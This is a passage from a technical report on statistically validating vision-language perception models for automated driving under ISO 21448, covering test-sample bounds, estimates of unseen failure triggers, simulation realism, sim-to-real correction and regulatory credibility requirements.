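P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

If ten triggering conditions are equally frequent and equally dangerous, each may account for only a tenth of the limit. For each condition, p must then be at most 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 clean trials to show, or 300,000 in total. Because the limit applies to the average, engineers can reduce the total to 30,000 by drawing trials at random from all ten conditions in proportion to their frequency, but they then learn less about each condition.

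The sum is a valid bound only if all harm arises through combinations that somebody has identified. It therefore covers area 2. Even a perfect result for all ten conditions gives no bound on the risk from a condition that nobody has identified.

### Frames from the same scene

A camera that records ten frames a second collects 3,000 frames in five minutes, but these are not 3,000 independent trials, because misses tend to come in runs. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the approximate number of independent frames they are worth:

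effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of frames, m the number per scene, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same scene. With 20 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and 3,000 frames are worth about 290. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

Recording each scene for longer barely helps. At this correlation, 20 frames from one scene provide as much information as 1.9 independent frames, and adding more frames can never raise that above 2. To get the equivalent of 3,000 independent frames, the testers would need about 1,575 scenes at 20 frames each, instead of 150.

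Even that applies only when bounding the error rate per frame. If p is the probability of a hazardous miss in a whole encounter, each scene is one trial, and 150 clean scenes give an upper bound of 2%. Scenes from the same town, week or camera may also be correlated. Running a VLM repeatedly on one image shows how much random sampling affects its output, but it doesn't add scenes.

### Failures with an unseen trigger

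The failures that testers have collected also contain information about those they haven't. Suppose they sort 600 failures by triggering condition. If nearly every condition appears dozens of times, the next failure will probably have a familiar cause. If many conditions appear only once, a new one is more likely. The Good-Turing estimate, which *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) states for any sample of items, turns this into a number:

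P(next failure has an unseen trigger) ≈ triggers seen exactly once / number of failures

If 18 of the triggers appear once each among the 600 failures, the estimate is 18/600, or 3%. This is the chance that a failure picked at random from the collection has a trigger that appears in none of the other 599.

The 3% is a share of failures, so testers must convert it into a risk. Suppose the 600 failures came from 60,000 hours of driving with an early prototype. Failures with a new trigger would then occur about 0.0003 times an hour. If one in 100 causes an injury, the risk is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 30 times the limit used above. Fixing every trigger on the list would not reduce this risk. Good-Turing estimates the share of failures that the missing conditions cause, and the Bayesian-network method described earlier can help engineers look for those conditions.

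The estimate depends on how the testers sort the failures by trigger. If they count headlights, low sun and reflections from a wet road as separate triggers, more triggers will appear only once than if they count them all as glare. Merging categories until only six triggers appear once would reduce the estimate to 1% without making the car safer. Sorting is especially hard for a VLM because testers may not know whether the light, the prompt or the object caused a miss. The failures also have to be a random sample from ordinary driving, because if the test drivers sought out difficult roads, the 3% applies to those roads instead.

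*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound, valid whenever testers stop, on the probability that a trial reveals a new kind of failure. A bound calculated for a fixed number of trials loses its guarantee if testers keep checking it and stop when they like the result. The paper's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the probability is u or more. Each trial without a new kind of failure increases the stake, and each new kind reduces it. Once the stake is large enough, testers can reject that value of u. A new series of bets starts at every trial because the true probability falls as testers find more failures, and losses from earlier discoveries would otherwise keep the bound too high.

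Their probability refers to the next trial rather than the next failure, so it corresponds to the 0.0003 per hour above, not the 3%. They also suggest a practical definition of a new failure as one that the existing countermeasures would not have prevented. This definition suits SOTIF well. If shading the camera fixes both the misses caused by headlights and those caused by low sun, the two can count as one trigger, and merging them no longer makes the estimate look better than it is.

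On recorded sessions with coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound, even one not corrected for repeated checking. They have not tested it on driving, where independent trials are harder to obtain. The basic method assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs after release, although an extension allows for known differences.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing with a threshold, so that the estimate can also include conditions that have been seen, but too few times to support a claim of reliability. If a VLM's p must not exceed 10⁻³, a single successful encounter with a trailer carrying cars is almost no evidence that the model meets that limit.

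### Scenario frequencies from fleet data

Estimates of f require data on how often each scenario occurs, and customers' cars are the obvious source. Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing a way to collect such data without transmitting whole recordings. At each moment, software assigns every vehicle near the car one lengthwise action, such as braking, and one sideways action, such as changing lanes. It then fits a curve, for example a fifth-degree polynomial, to the motion during each action. The car could send the action names and the curves' coefficients. Engineers can use these to find, for example, every cut-in followed by braking and recreate it in a simulator.

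The aim is to model how often each combination of actions, speeds and distances occurs in traffic. Their 2024 account covers the compression step but does not settle how to represent these joint frequencies. Joint frequencies are essential because ISO requires analysts to account for dependence between triggering conditions and scenarios, such as that between low sun and the evening rush.

Engineers can use such frequencies to test dangerous cases more often. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues estimate the distributions of scenario parameters from driving data and draw more tests from their extremes. Testers then have to weight the results to estimate the risk on real roads. If glare accounts for 1% of driving but 50% of the tests, each failure in glare counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Betschinske and colleagues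 found no published case in which anyone had used this weighting to justify a shorter road test.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, ask how much data is needed to conclude that any unseen category is rare. They cut drone recordings of German highways into three-second scenes of up to nine vehicles and trained a neural network to group similar scenes into categories. They then applied the coupon collector's problem, treating each scene as a random draw from the categories. The table shows how many scenes are needed for a 95% chance of drawing every category at least once, including a hypothetical unseen one.

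| Frequency of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The bottom row is close to 300,000, the value the 3/n rule gives for an event with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. When the new category is the rarest, the simulation adds little to that rule. In the top row, the number of categories matters because dividing the same traffic more finely makes some existing categories rare. The 9,841 training scenes would therefore be enough for 64 categories but not for 128.

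These figures are approximate, since Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulations than their formula required. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping appeared about equally often. This helps train the network, but the frequencies no longer match those on the highway.

A scenario database can cover every combination of road and manoeuvre on its list even if the list has no entry for a flooded underpass. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes coverage (whether the collected scenarios include all relevant aspects of the ODD) from completeness (whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD).

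For a VLM, the larger gap is that all these projects record how vehicles move. Two cut-ins with the same motion look identical in these records, even if one car carries an advertisement showing a pedestrian. To estimate how often such triggers occur, a carmaker would have to keep a random sample of camera images with the VLM's prompts and answers. Storage, bandwidth and privacy limit how many images it can collect.

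### What "unknown" means for a pretrained model

Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that a manufacturer and a testing organisation may count different scenarios as known because their scenario databases differ. With a pretrained VLM, a scenario can also be new to the analysts but common in the training data.

A mattress in the lane may be missing from every driving database, even though photographs of mattresses are common on the web. Conversely, the carmaker's engineers know exactly how their wide-angle camera distorts the edge of the image, but the training data may contain nothing like it. Analysts can't check either case if the supplier doesn't disclose the data. The number of training images doesn't help much because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, a sample shows how much remains unseen only if it is random. Photographs that people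 chose to post online are not a random sample of what a car's camera records.

Test images, such as PeSOTIF's, may also have been in the model's training data. A correct answer about an image the model was trained on is weak evidence of how it will handle new images. Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 failure-free trials used public driving datasets that the supplier may have included in training. It is safer to count only the other 1,000, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Images the carmaker records after the model's training ends avoid this problem, as long as nobody uses them for later training.

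Another weakness of Good-Turing estimates and the coupon calculation is that they treat scenes in one category as interchangeable. If a VLM reports a grey mattress on dark asphalt but misses a striped one beside a road marking, "mattress in the lane" is a known category that still contains an unknown hazard. The problem isn't limited to VLMs. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that a vehicle's behaviour doesn't always vary smoothly between neighbouring test scenarios, and a survey that found no method for ensuring that it does. A VLM makes the problem worse because its answer also depends on the prompt. In the paraphrase tests described earlier, rewording the prompt changed many answers even though the image stayed the same.

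Testers can still use broad categories if they choose scenes at random within each one and report a failure rate instead of a pass. Scenes with the striped mattress then count toward the rate in proportion to how often they occur.

### What survives an update

A model update changes p, so 3,000 clean trials of the old version don't establish a limit for the new one. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can change its behaviour enough that earlier results no longer represent it. A Bayesian analysis could count the old version's trials as partial evidence, but they found no standard method for deciding how much weight to give them and recommend starting from a neutral assumption.

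The decomposition shows which evidence a carmaker can reuse after changing the perception model. The frequency of obstacles in low sun, f, depends on the roads and the car's routes, so it still applies. The probability of injury after a miss, h, may still apply if the rest of the car stays the same and the misses don't last longer. The carmaker has to recalculate the Good-Turing estimate, because the new version may have different failures.

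Engineers can measure p again by running the new version on stored camera images, without recording new ones. Betschinske and colleagues describe such replays as common industry practice when only the software changes. For a component that only reports obstacles, the stored images remain suitable as long as the camera and image processing are the same. However, the replay counts as a new test only if nobody used those images to choose or adjust the new version. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If engineers try ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

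Carmakers cannot use any of these calculations for a hosted model without a fixed version number, because they would not know when the model had changed and their evidence no longer applied.

### Does broad training shrink the unknown area?

The case for a VLM is that its training data includes far more kinds of objects than any driving dataset, so it is less likely to miss an object the analysts didn't list. Their list would still be incomplete, but more of the missing scenarios would belong in area 4, where the car behaves safely. On this view, the carmaker doesn't need to know what is in the training data, because Clause 11 concerns the remaining risk, not whether the analysts can explain it.

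The counterargument is that the remaining failures become harder to anticipate. Engineers can look for gaps in training data they chose themselves, but they can't do this with a VLM's training data. The VLM's worksheet also already needed six rows that aren't in the classical lists. If failures are rare and each has a different cause, testers may also need to do much more driving to find them.

A model can fail less often than another overall but more often from triggers nobody has seen before. Suppose a conventional detector and a VLM each process the same 60,000 hours of driving. The detector has 600 failures, including 18 with a trigger that appears only once. The VLM has 100 failures, including 30 with a trigger that appears only once. The VLM fails a sixth as often, but its estimated rate of failures with a new trigger is higher, at 30 per 60,000 hours compared with 18 for the detector.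 If engineers then fixed every known trigger, the detector would have the lower remaining risk.

The PeSOTIF results can't settle the question, because the dataset's creators selected difficult images instead of sampling ordinary driving.

A better comparison would use a random sample of new drives, recorded after both models' training had ended. Reviewers would sort the failures into the same categories without knowing which model produced them. If the VLM had a clearly lower rate of failures whose triggers occurred only once, that would support the view that broad training shrinks the unknown area. The invented counts of 18 and 30 would not be decisive, because the difference of 12 is less than twice its standard error of about 7.

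To test whether the VLM's failures are harder to map than the detector's, analysts would list the triggering conditions they expect for each model before seeing any results. If they listed the conditions behind 90% of the detector's failures but only 50% of the VLM's, the VLM's unknown area would be harder to map, even if it were smaller. The carmaker could still use the VLM but would have to rely more on random road samples and less on its worksheet of triggering conditions.

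## What simulation can show, and how far to trust it

A carmaker that needs 3,000 clean encounters with obstacles in low sun has good reason to simulate them. A simulator can run them overnight and repeat any of them exactly, without putting anyone at risk. Whether the results count as evidence depends on what the carmaker wants to claim.

Showing that a failure exists is the least demanding use of simulation. If a VLM outputs "clear" for a simulated scene with a van in the lane, testers have found something to investigate, even if the van looks crude. They can repeat the test with a real van, so a false alarm leads only to one extra test.

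To claim that a factor causes a failure, testers need matched scenes that differ only in that factor, like the pairs with and without an obstacle that Cercola and colleagues built in CARLA. The scenes also have to be realistic enough that the factor would cause the same failure outside the simulator.

Claims about rates are the hardest to support. "The VLM misses 2% of obstacles in low sun" holds on real roads only if simulated images cause the same misses as real ones and the scenes occur in the same proportions as on the road. In the CARLA scenes, which the researchers designed around a hazard, 58.1% of Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths entered the obstacle's space. The figure was 2.5% when they tested the model on 273 moments from ordinary recordings with a stationary object close by. Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which gave no reason to brake. Each figure describes only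 the scenes tested, and neither is a crash rate.

### Altered photographs and game engines

The simplest simulation changes the pixels of a real image, as in the noise and brightness tests on Alpamayo R1. Everything else stays the same, so the original and altered images form an almost perfect matched pair. Apart from random sampling, any change in the model's answer must come from the alteration. The method can therefore support claims that a failure exists and that the alteration caused it.

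An altered recording may not represent a real condition. Fog, for example, hides distant objects more than near ones. Under the standard formula, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−3.9d/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility. With 100 metres of visibility, an object 10 metres away keeps about 68% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 14%. A uniform grey layer reduces the contrast of both equally, so it hides the near object too much or the far one too little. In PeSOTIF, models ranked differently under natural degradation than under partly artificial degradation, though that dataset cannot show why. Altered recordings also limit testers to open-loop tests, because the next frame is the same whatever the model decides.

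A game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, computes each image from three-dimensional shapes, surface materials and light sources. The driving simulator CARLA runs on Unreal. The engine stores every object's position, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Testers can remove one obstacle, leave the rest of the scene unchanged and let the car drive on. Few methods offer better control for testing claims about cause in a closed loop, where the car's actions affect what it sees next.

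Simulation's weakness is the appearance of what it renders. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes camera and other sensor data, which suit tests of perception, from simulators' own scenario formats, which suit tests of planning and control. A scenario file may place a mattress correctly, but a VLM's answer also depends on how the simulator renders it.

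*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concluded that real tests remain pivotal for perception because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Later results are mixed. The obstacle detector that Cercola and colleagues trained on CARLA images failed on reconstructed recordings, but the pedestrian decoders described earlier, also trained on simulated images, worked on most real images taken at about 5 metres. Testers therefore have to measure how well results transfer for each function and distance.

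### Reconstructed drives

A newer kind of simulator rebuilds a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene. NVIDIA's tool for this is NuRec, and *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a faster version.

1. Engineers supply images from one to five cameras, sampled two to four times a second, with each camera's position and direction.
2. A neural network estimates how far away each point in the images is and whether it belongs to the road, the sky, the recording car or something that can move.
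3. The network fills the scene with small, semi-transparent blobs called Gaussians. Each has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour.
4. It gives the blobs on vehicles and people a path over time and stores the sky as a separate background.
5. To produce a new image, the software projects the blobs onto a virtual camera and blends their colours.

The original NuRec adjusts the blobs separately for each scene, which takes about 75 minutes. The faster version takes about 1.5 seconds.

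AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, runs a driving model in a closed loop. It sends camera images to the model, receives a planned path, moves the car along it and updates the other road users. NuRec then renders images from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats.

Reconstructions have a large advantage over game-engine scenes for estimating rates. If engineers pick recordings at random from a fleet, the reconstructed scenes occur in roughly the proportions found on the road, whereas the people who build game-engine scenes have to choose the proportions themselves.

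Images from reconstructed scenes are most reliable near the path of the recording car. *Apollo World* (2026) notes that these scenes can show artefacts from new viewpoints and that inserted objects may not match their surroundings. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measured the effect of new viewpoints by replaying simulated drives at different distances from the recorded path. It used the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of simulated and real video. A lower FVD means more realistic video, and NuRec's FVD rose sharply as the car moved away from the path. This matters less for braking than for steering, since a car that brakes later than the recorded one still passes through places that the cameras saw.

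The usual image-quality scores are also too coarse to show whether small obstacles are reproduced. On a public benchmark, *Instant NuRec* compared its images with real ones after shrinking both to 240 by 160 pixels. At that size, with a camera that covers 70 degrees, a 60-centimetre obstacle 50 metres away is about two pixels wide. The reconstruction could omit it and keep almost the same score. The method also describes each movement by three points in time, which is too few to reproduce the limb motion of a walking pedestrian.

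NVIDIA added a more relevant check, which compared an object detector's precision and recall on views rendered from new positions with its results on real images. A carmaker can run the same check with its VLM.

Even good reconstructions can leave the failure rate unclear. In the first closed-loop test by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 had a frontal collision in about a quarter of the runs without an added obstacle. Nobody ran the model on the real roads, so these collisions could come from the model, the reconstruction or both. The increase in collisions with the obstacle present is evidence that the obstacle caused some of them, but neither collision rate can be used to estimate the rate in real driving.

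### Generated worlds

A generative world model produces new video instead of rebuilding a recording. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into images. It starts from one real frame and a text prompt that sets the weather and light. At each step, it also receives a simplified drawing of the next moments, with lane lines and a box for each road user, and a memory of the frames it has already made. Within AlpaSim, it replaces NuRec as the source of images.

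Such a model can show things that nobody recorded, such as snow on a road filmed in summer, so it is well suited to finding out whether a failure exists. Unusual objects are harder to show. When NVIDIA's researchers edited an unusual object into the first frame without adding a box for it to the drawing, the two inputs conflicted, which often led to visual artefacts and inconsistent motion. They then trained a variant on drawings from which they had randomly removed some of the moving objects' boxes, so that it learned to keep objects that had no box. A carmaker testing for forgotten obstacles would need such a variant or an accurate box for every object.

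The generative model redraws every pixel for each version of a scene, so a difference in the VLM's answers may not come from the change testers intended. If the prompt changes from "dry" to "rain", the road layout looks much the same, but a distant cyclist may also look slightly different. Testers can generate each version several times with different random noise to see how much the answers vary when the weather stays the same. Rain is a plausible cause only if the answers differ more between dry and rainy versions than among the dry ones.

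The model also generates frames in batches, and the car has to follow a fixed path during each batch. With four cameras, a batch lasts 0.53 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 8 metres. The car travels about the same distance when the obstacle-reporting VLM, which answers twice a second, misses one report, so the simulator's delay could cause a collision instead of the VLM. Realism also declines during a run. In 20-second runs of the best version, the FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

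NVIDIA's main evidence for both simulators is that they rank driving models in the same order as NuRec does. *Instant NuRec* compared five configurations in 140 scenes, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* compared four in 501. Three of those four were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two or one of its cameras, and their order matched the number of cameras, which is not a very demanding test. More importantly, a simulator that doubled every failure rate would still produce the right ranking.

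Both comparisons also use NuRec reconstructions in place of real drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* justifies this by counting incidents only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path, where the reconstructions are best. This is reasonable, but it excludes the drives in which the simulated car strayed furthest. A developer can use these results to choose between two models, but a claim about a failure rate requires a comparison with real drives.

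### Searching for failures automatically

Testing random scenes is an inefficient way to find rare failures. A search program instead proposes a scenario, runs it in a simulator, scores how badly the system performed and uses the score to choose the next scenario. Evolutionary methods make random changes to the scenarios where the system has performed worst so far, and reinforcement learning trains a program to propose scenarios where the system performs badly. The newest approach uses language models.

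In October 2026, researchers at the University of York described such a generator, which runs on one laptop, in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Their test system is a small robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order in a circular room without hitting anything. It senses obstacles with seven lidar beams and learned to navigate by trial and error.

Each scenario is a JSON file containing a name, a written description, the robot's starting point, the position, angle and size of each obstacle, and the number and position of the tiles. One language model writes four scenarios at a time, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. Ordinary software then checks the format. Unity runs each scenario 50 times because the robot's choices are partly random.

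If the robot succeeds in at most 45 runs, collides more than 24 times or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the generator writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it uses its recent history to write different ones.

The researchers compared 512 generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded less often and collided more in the generated scenarios. In one of the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. A revised version meant to clear a way out reduced the collisions to 89 but raised the number of runs that timed out from 2 to 15. Another scenario, with obstacles placed to block the most direct routes, sounded difficult but caused no collisions.

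The researchers group the worst scenarios by themes in their descriptions to map failures to triggering conditions. They list "dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point" as a layout that makes the planner oscillate until the robot gets stuck. They also list a blocked tile that forces the robot to reverse, which it does blindly because it has no rear lidar beams.

These entries are good evidence that failures exist, but weaker evidence of their causes. The themes come from the language model's own descriptions, and the researchers report no matched runs with only the cluster removed. The difference between generated and random scenarios could also be due to the number of obstacles and tiles. The generator usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random methods varied both numbers. Random layouts that always used the maximum would be a fairer baseline.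 Some generated scenarios exceeded the 10-obstacle limit, so failures in them fall outside the robot's specified conditions.

The test used no camera, so it gives no direct evidence about VLMs. A carmaker could adapt the file format by adding fields for light, surface texture and prompt wording, but the findings would then also depend on how well the simulator renders light and texture.

### Why failures found by search need weights

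A search program is designed to find scenarios in which the system fails, so the failure rate in those scenarios mostly reflects how well the program searches. The York generator's scenarios also covered less of the room than random ones, with obstacles concentrated along eight directions from the centre. A 30% failure rate in such scenarios would not imply a 30% failure rate in ordinary ones.

Importance weights can correct for this if testers know how the search chose its scenarios. The previous section used the idea to discount failures in glare. In general, each test x receives the weight

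w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is the probability of that scenario on the road and q its probability in the test. The estimated real rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests. Suppose glare occurs in 1% of real encounters and testers run 1,000 simulated ones.

| | Share on the road | Tests | Failures | Weight per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 500 | 50 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 |
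| No glare | 99% | 500 | 5 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

The raw failure rate is 5.5%. The weighted rate is (50 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) / 1,000, or about 1.1%. Almost all of the weighted rate comes from the five failures without glare, so its uncertainty is about ±0.9 percentage points. With a thousand random encounters, the uncertainty would have been about ±0.6 points. Concentrating on glare therefore gave the testers more information about glare but a less precise overall rate. The method improves the overall estimate only if the extra tests cover the conditions that account for most of the real risk.

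Weighting can't correct for scenarios that the search would never produce. If q is zero for an obstacle between the eight favoured directions, the weighted estimate misses any failures there. When a language model generates the scenarios, testers usually can't calculate q at all, because each scenario depends on the prompt, the critic and the history of earlier runs.

A practical answer is to use the search only to find where failures occur. Testers then define a category, such as glare with a small obstacle, and draw new scenes at random inside and outside it, with probabilities fixed in advance. They can weight these new results and keep the original failures as examples for the worksheet of triggering conditions.

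### The simulation gap for vision-language models

Even with the right scenarios, a component may behave differently on simulated images than on the matching real ones. This simulation gap can make a VLM perform either better or worse in simulation than it would on real images.

A rendering artefact can itself become a triggering condition. Blur or ghosting around a reconstructed van may cause the VLM to miss the van, although it would report the real one. An inserted object with the wrong shading may be easier to detect than a real one. In an obstacle test, the second error is worse because it makes the system look safer than it is.

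Simulation can also remove real triggering conditions. NVIDIA's researchers used a VLM to find and discard clips with visual defects, such as coloured fringes caused by the lens, from the training data for *NVIDIA OmniDreams*. This makes sense for producing clean video, but a car's camera will still produce those fringes. The researchers also trained a version that repairs artefacts in reconstructed images, which could remove real debris as well as ghost images. If a reconstruction blurs the lettering on a truck, testers cannot test whether the words would have influenced the model's answer.

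Smaller differences may matter too. OmniDreams returns its frames as compressed JPEG images, so a carmaker whose cameras deliver uncompressed images would be testing its VLM on a different kind of input.

Some evidence suggests that more realistic images bring simulated driving behaviour closer to reality. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a real urban drive inside CARLA and ran a camera-based driving model on both CARLA's standard graphics and images made from Gaussians. The model's driving resembled the real runs more closely with the images made from Gaussians. The study tested only one driving model in one scenario, and it measured overall behaviour rather than missed obstacles.

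### Comparing real and simulated scenes in pairs

To measure the gap between simulation and reality, testers need real and simulated images of the same scenes. They can place obstacles on a test track, record the approach, reconstruct each scene in simulation and give the VLM both sets of images. The model version, prompt, image size and frame timing must be identical for both sets.

Random sampling in the VLM's output complicates the comparison between real and simulated images. Suppose a VLM misses a particular obstacle in 20% of runs on both kinds of image. With one run on each, the two results will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even if the simulator is perfect. Testers can measure this background disagreement by running the VLM twice on the same real images. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues faced a similar problem with robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation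 with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

Suppose testers compare 400 pairs and get these results.

| | Misses the obstacle in simulation | Reports it in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the obstacle in reality | 4 | 8 |
| Reports it in reality | 4 | 384 |

The real and simulated versions agree in 388 of 400 pairs (97%), but nearly all the agreement comes from easy scenes. The simulation reproduced only 4 of the 12 real failures. With so few failures, the true share of real failures it reproduces could be anywhere from about 14% to 61%.

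Testers should therefore compare the failures one by one. They can check each of the eight that occurred only in reality for something the simulated image lacks, such as glare on a wet surface. If they find an artefact behind any of the four that occurred only in simulation, they can repair it and see whether the failure disappears. After any repair they will need new pairs, since the simulator will now fit the old ones better than it fits other scenes.

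Pairs of real and rendered images are easiest to obtain along the recorded path, where reconstructions are most accurate. If the simulated car swerves off that path, there is no real image to compare with the rendered one. Engineers can fill part of this gap by driving the same stretch again at a different lane position, or by leaving one camera out of the reconstruction and comparing its real images with rendered ones.

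### Correcting the simulated failure rate

Once testers have pairs, they can correct a large simulation with a small number of real tests. The basic formula is

real rate ≈ simulated rate + mean paired difference

where the difference for a pair is 1 if the VLM fails only in reality, −1 if it fails only in simulation and 0 otherwise. Suppose it fails in 2.0% of 100,000 simulated scenes. With the 400 pairs above, the mean difference is (8 − 4) / 400, or 1.0 percentage point, and the corrected rate is 3.0%.

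The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs. The variance of one paired difference is

(8 + 4) / 400 − 0.01² = 0.0299

and the standard error of the mean is √(0.0299 / 400), or 0.86 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore 3.0% ± 1.7 points. The 100,000 simulated scenes contribute an error of less than 0.1 points. Increasing them to a million would leave the interval practically unchanged, whereas narrowing it to ± 0.5 points would take about 4,600 pairs.

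In this example, the simulation does not improve the estimate. Twelve of the 400 real tests failed, which alone gives an estimated failure rate of 3.0% ± 1.7 points. As Badithela and colleagues explain, the correction helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do. Here the variance is 0.0299 for the paired differences and 0.0291 for the real results.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improves the formula by giving the simulation less weight when it predicts reality poorly. In the example, the best weight is about 0.48, and the interval shrinks to ± 1.5 points. About 470 real tests alone would give the same precision, so the 100,000 simulated scenes replace about 70 real tests.

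A better simulator would save more. If it had reproduced 8 of the 12 real failures and produced none of its own, the basic formula would give ± 1.0 point, equivalent to almost 1,200 real tests. (With so few failures, all these intervals are approximate.)

In tests with actual simulators, the benefit of simulation has ranged from large to almost none. Luo and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA, compared real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 further simulations were as precise as 807 real drives. A high correlation is easier to achieve for this distance than for a rare missed obstacle, because the distance varies in every drive and the reconstruction starts from the same recorded traffic. When they tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the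 correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and the uncorrected simulation brought almost no benefit.

Badithela and colleagues found a similar spread. In one test with 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulations narrowed the interval by 14%, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter. In another test, the correlation was about zero and simulation did not help.

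*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to robot tasks in scenes reconstructed from Gaussians. It calculates separate intervals for the paired difference and the simulated rate, then adds them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the paired difference because that estimate has far fewer tests. For the VLM example, a normal approximation gives a slightly wider interval of ±1.9 points.

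All these calculations require the pairs to be sampled at random from the same scenes as the large simulation. Testers who choose pairs because they look interesting, or fill the simulation with scenarios found by a search, have to apply importance weights first. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often lean towards interesting or safety-critical scenes.

Simulation can reduce the real testing needed to estimate a failure rate only if it reproduces some of the failures, which limits its use when failures are very rare. Suppose a VLM never fails in 100,000 simulated encounters, and 400 pairs of simulated and real tests reveal no failure that occurs only in reality. By the rule of three, the real failure rate could still be as high as 0.75%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 pairs, and the 3,000 real tests in those pairs would be enough to support the lower limit without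 any simulation.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated driving systems, allows manufacturers to submit results from virtual tests if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The text adopted in 2022 divides credibility into five properties:

- capability, meaning what the tools can do and what risks come with using them
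- accuracy, or how well they reproduce measured data
- correctness, which concerns the soundness of their data and algorithms
- usability, including the training that users need
- fitness for purpose, that is, for assessing this driving system in its ODD

The manufacturer also has to document its data, assumptions and tool versions, check which inputs the results are sensitive to, and compare simulated results with physical tests. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle rules, use much the same framework. Both bodies are still revising their rules for automated driving, so a manufacturer has to work from the amended texts when it applies for approval.

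This framework covers simulation tools in general, from tyre models to traffic models, and was not designed specifically for learned perception. UNECE's earlier regulation for automated lane keeping was also written in physical terms. According to Hoss and colleagues, it requires a minimum field of view and tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of that field. A simulator can reproduce those positions and distances accurately, but a VLM may still make different errors on simulated images than on real ones.

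The general wording allows a suitable test. A manufacturer must choose what to measure when it compares simulation with reality, and for a VLM it can measure the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. That share applies only to the combination of simulator, model and prompt tested. An assessor who has accepted a simulator for one VLM should therefore ask for new pairs of real and simulated results when the manufacturer updates the model, even if the simulator is unchanged.

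## Monitors, restrictions and the safety argument

If road tests confirm that a VLM misses too many obstacles in low sun, Clause 8 of ISO 21448 requires the developers to change the system or limit its use. The superseded specification (ISO, 2019) gives examples of such measures, many of which also apply to a VLM.

### Changing or restricting the system

Modifying the system can mean using a sharper camera, rewriting the prompt or adding another kind of sensor. The guidance that restored Alpamayo-1.5's braking would also count. Radar is the obvious second sensor, because sunlight doesn't blind it. In one of ISO's examples, the afternoon sun blinds the camera and the car continues with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. But narrow metal structures can make radar trigger unnecessary braking, and a foam mattress reflects little of its signal. Radar therefore helps most with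 cars and vans, and less with the unusual objects that the VLM was chosen to report.

The carmaker can also narrow the ODD, for instance by limiting the car to 10 m/s in strong glare. This works only if the car recognises strong glare while driving, so each restriction adds a condition the car must detect. ISO's list of measures therefore includes recognising when the car leaves its ODD.

Handing control to the driver takes time. In ISO's example, a snowstorm blinds all the sensors and the car prompts the driver to take over. ISO requires the handover itself to be controllable and to add no risk. A car at 15 m/s reaches an obstacle 50 metres away in 3.3 seconds, which leaves a distracted driver little time to look up, understand the scene and brake. A handover therefore suits a snowstorm that builds up over minutes better than a mattress in the lane.

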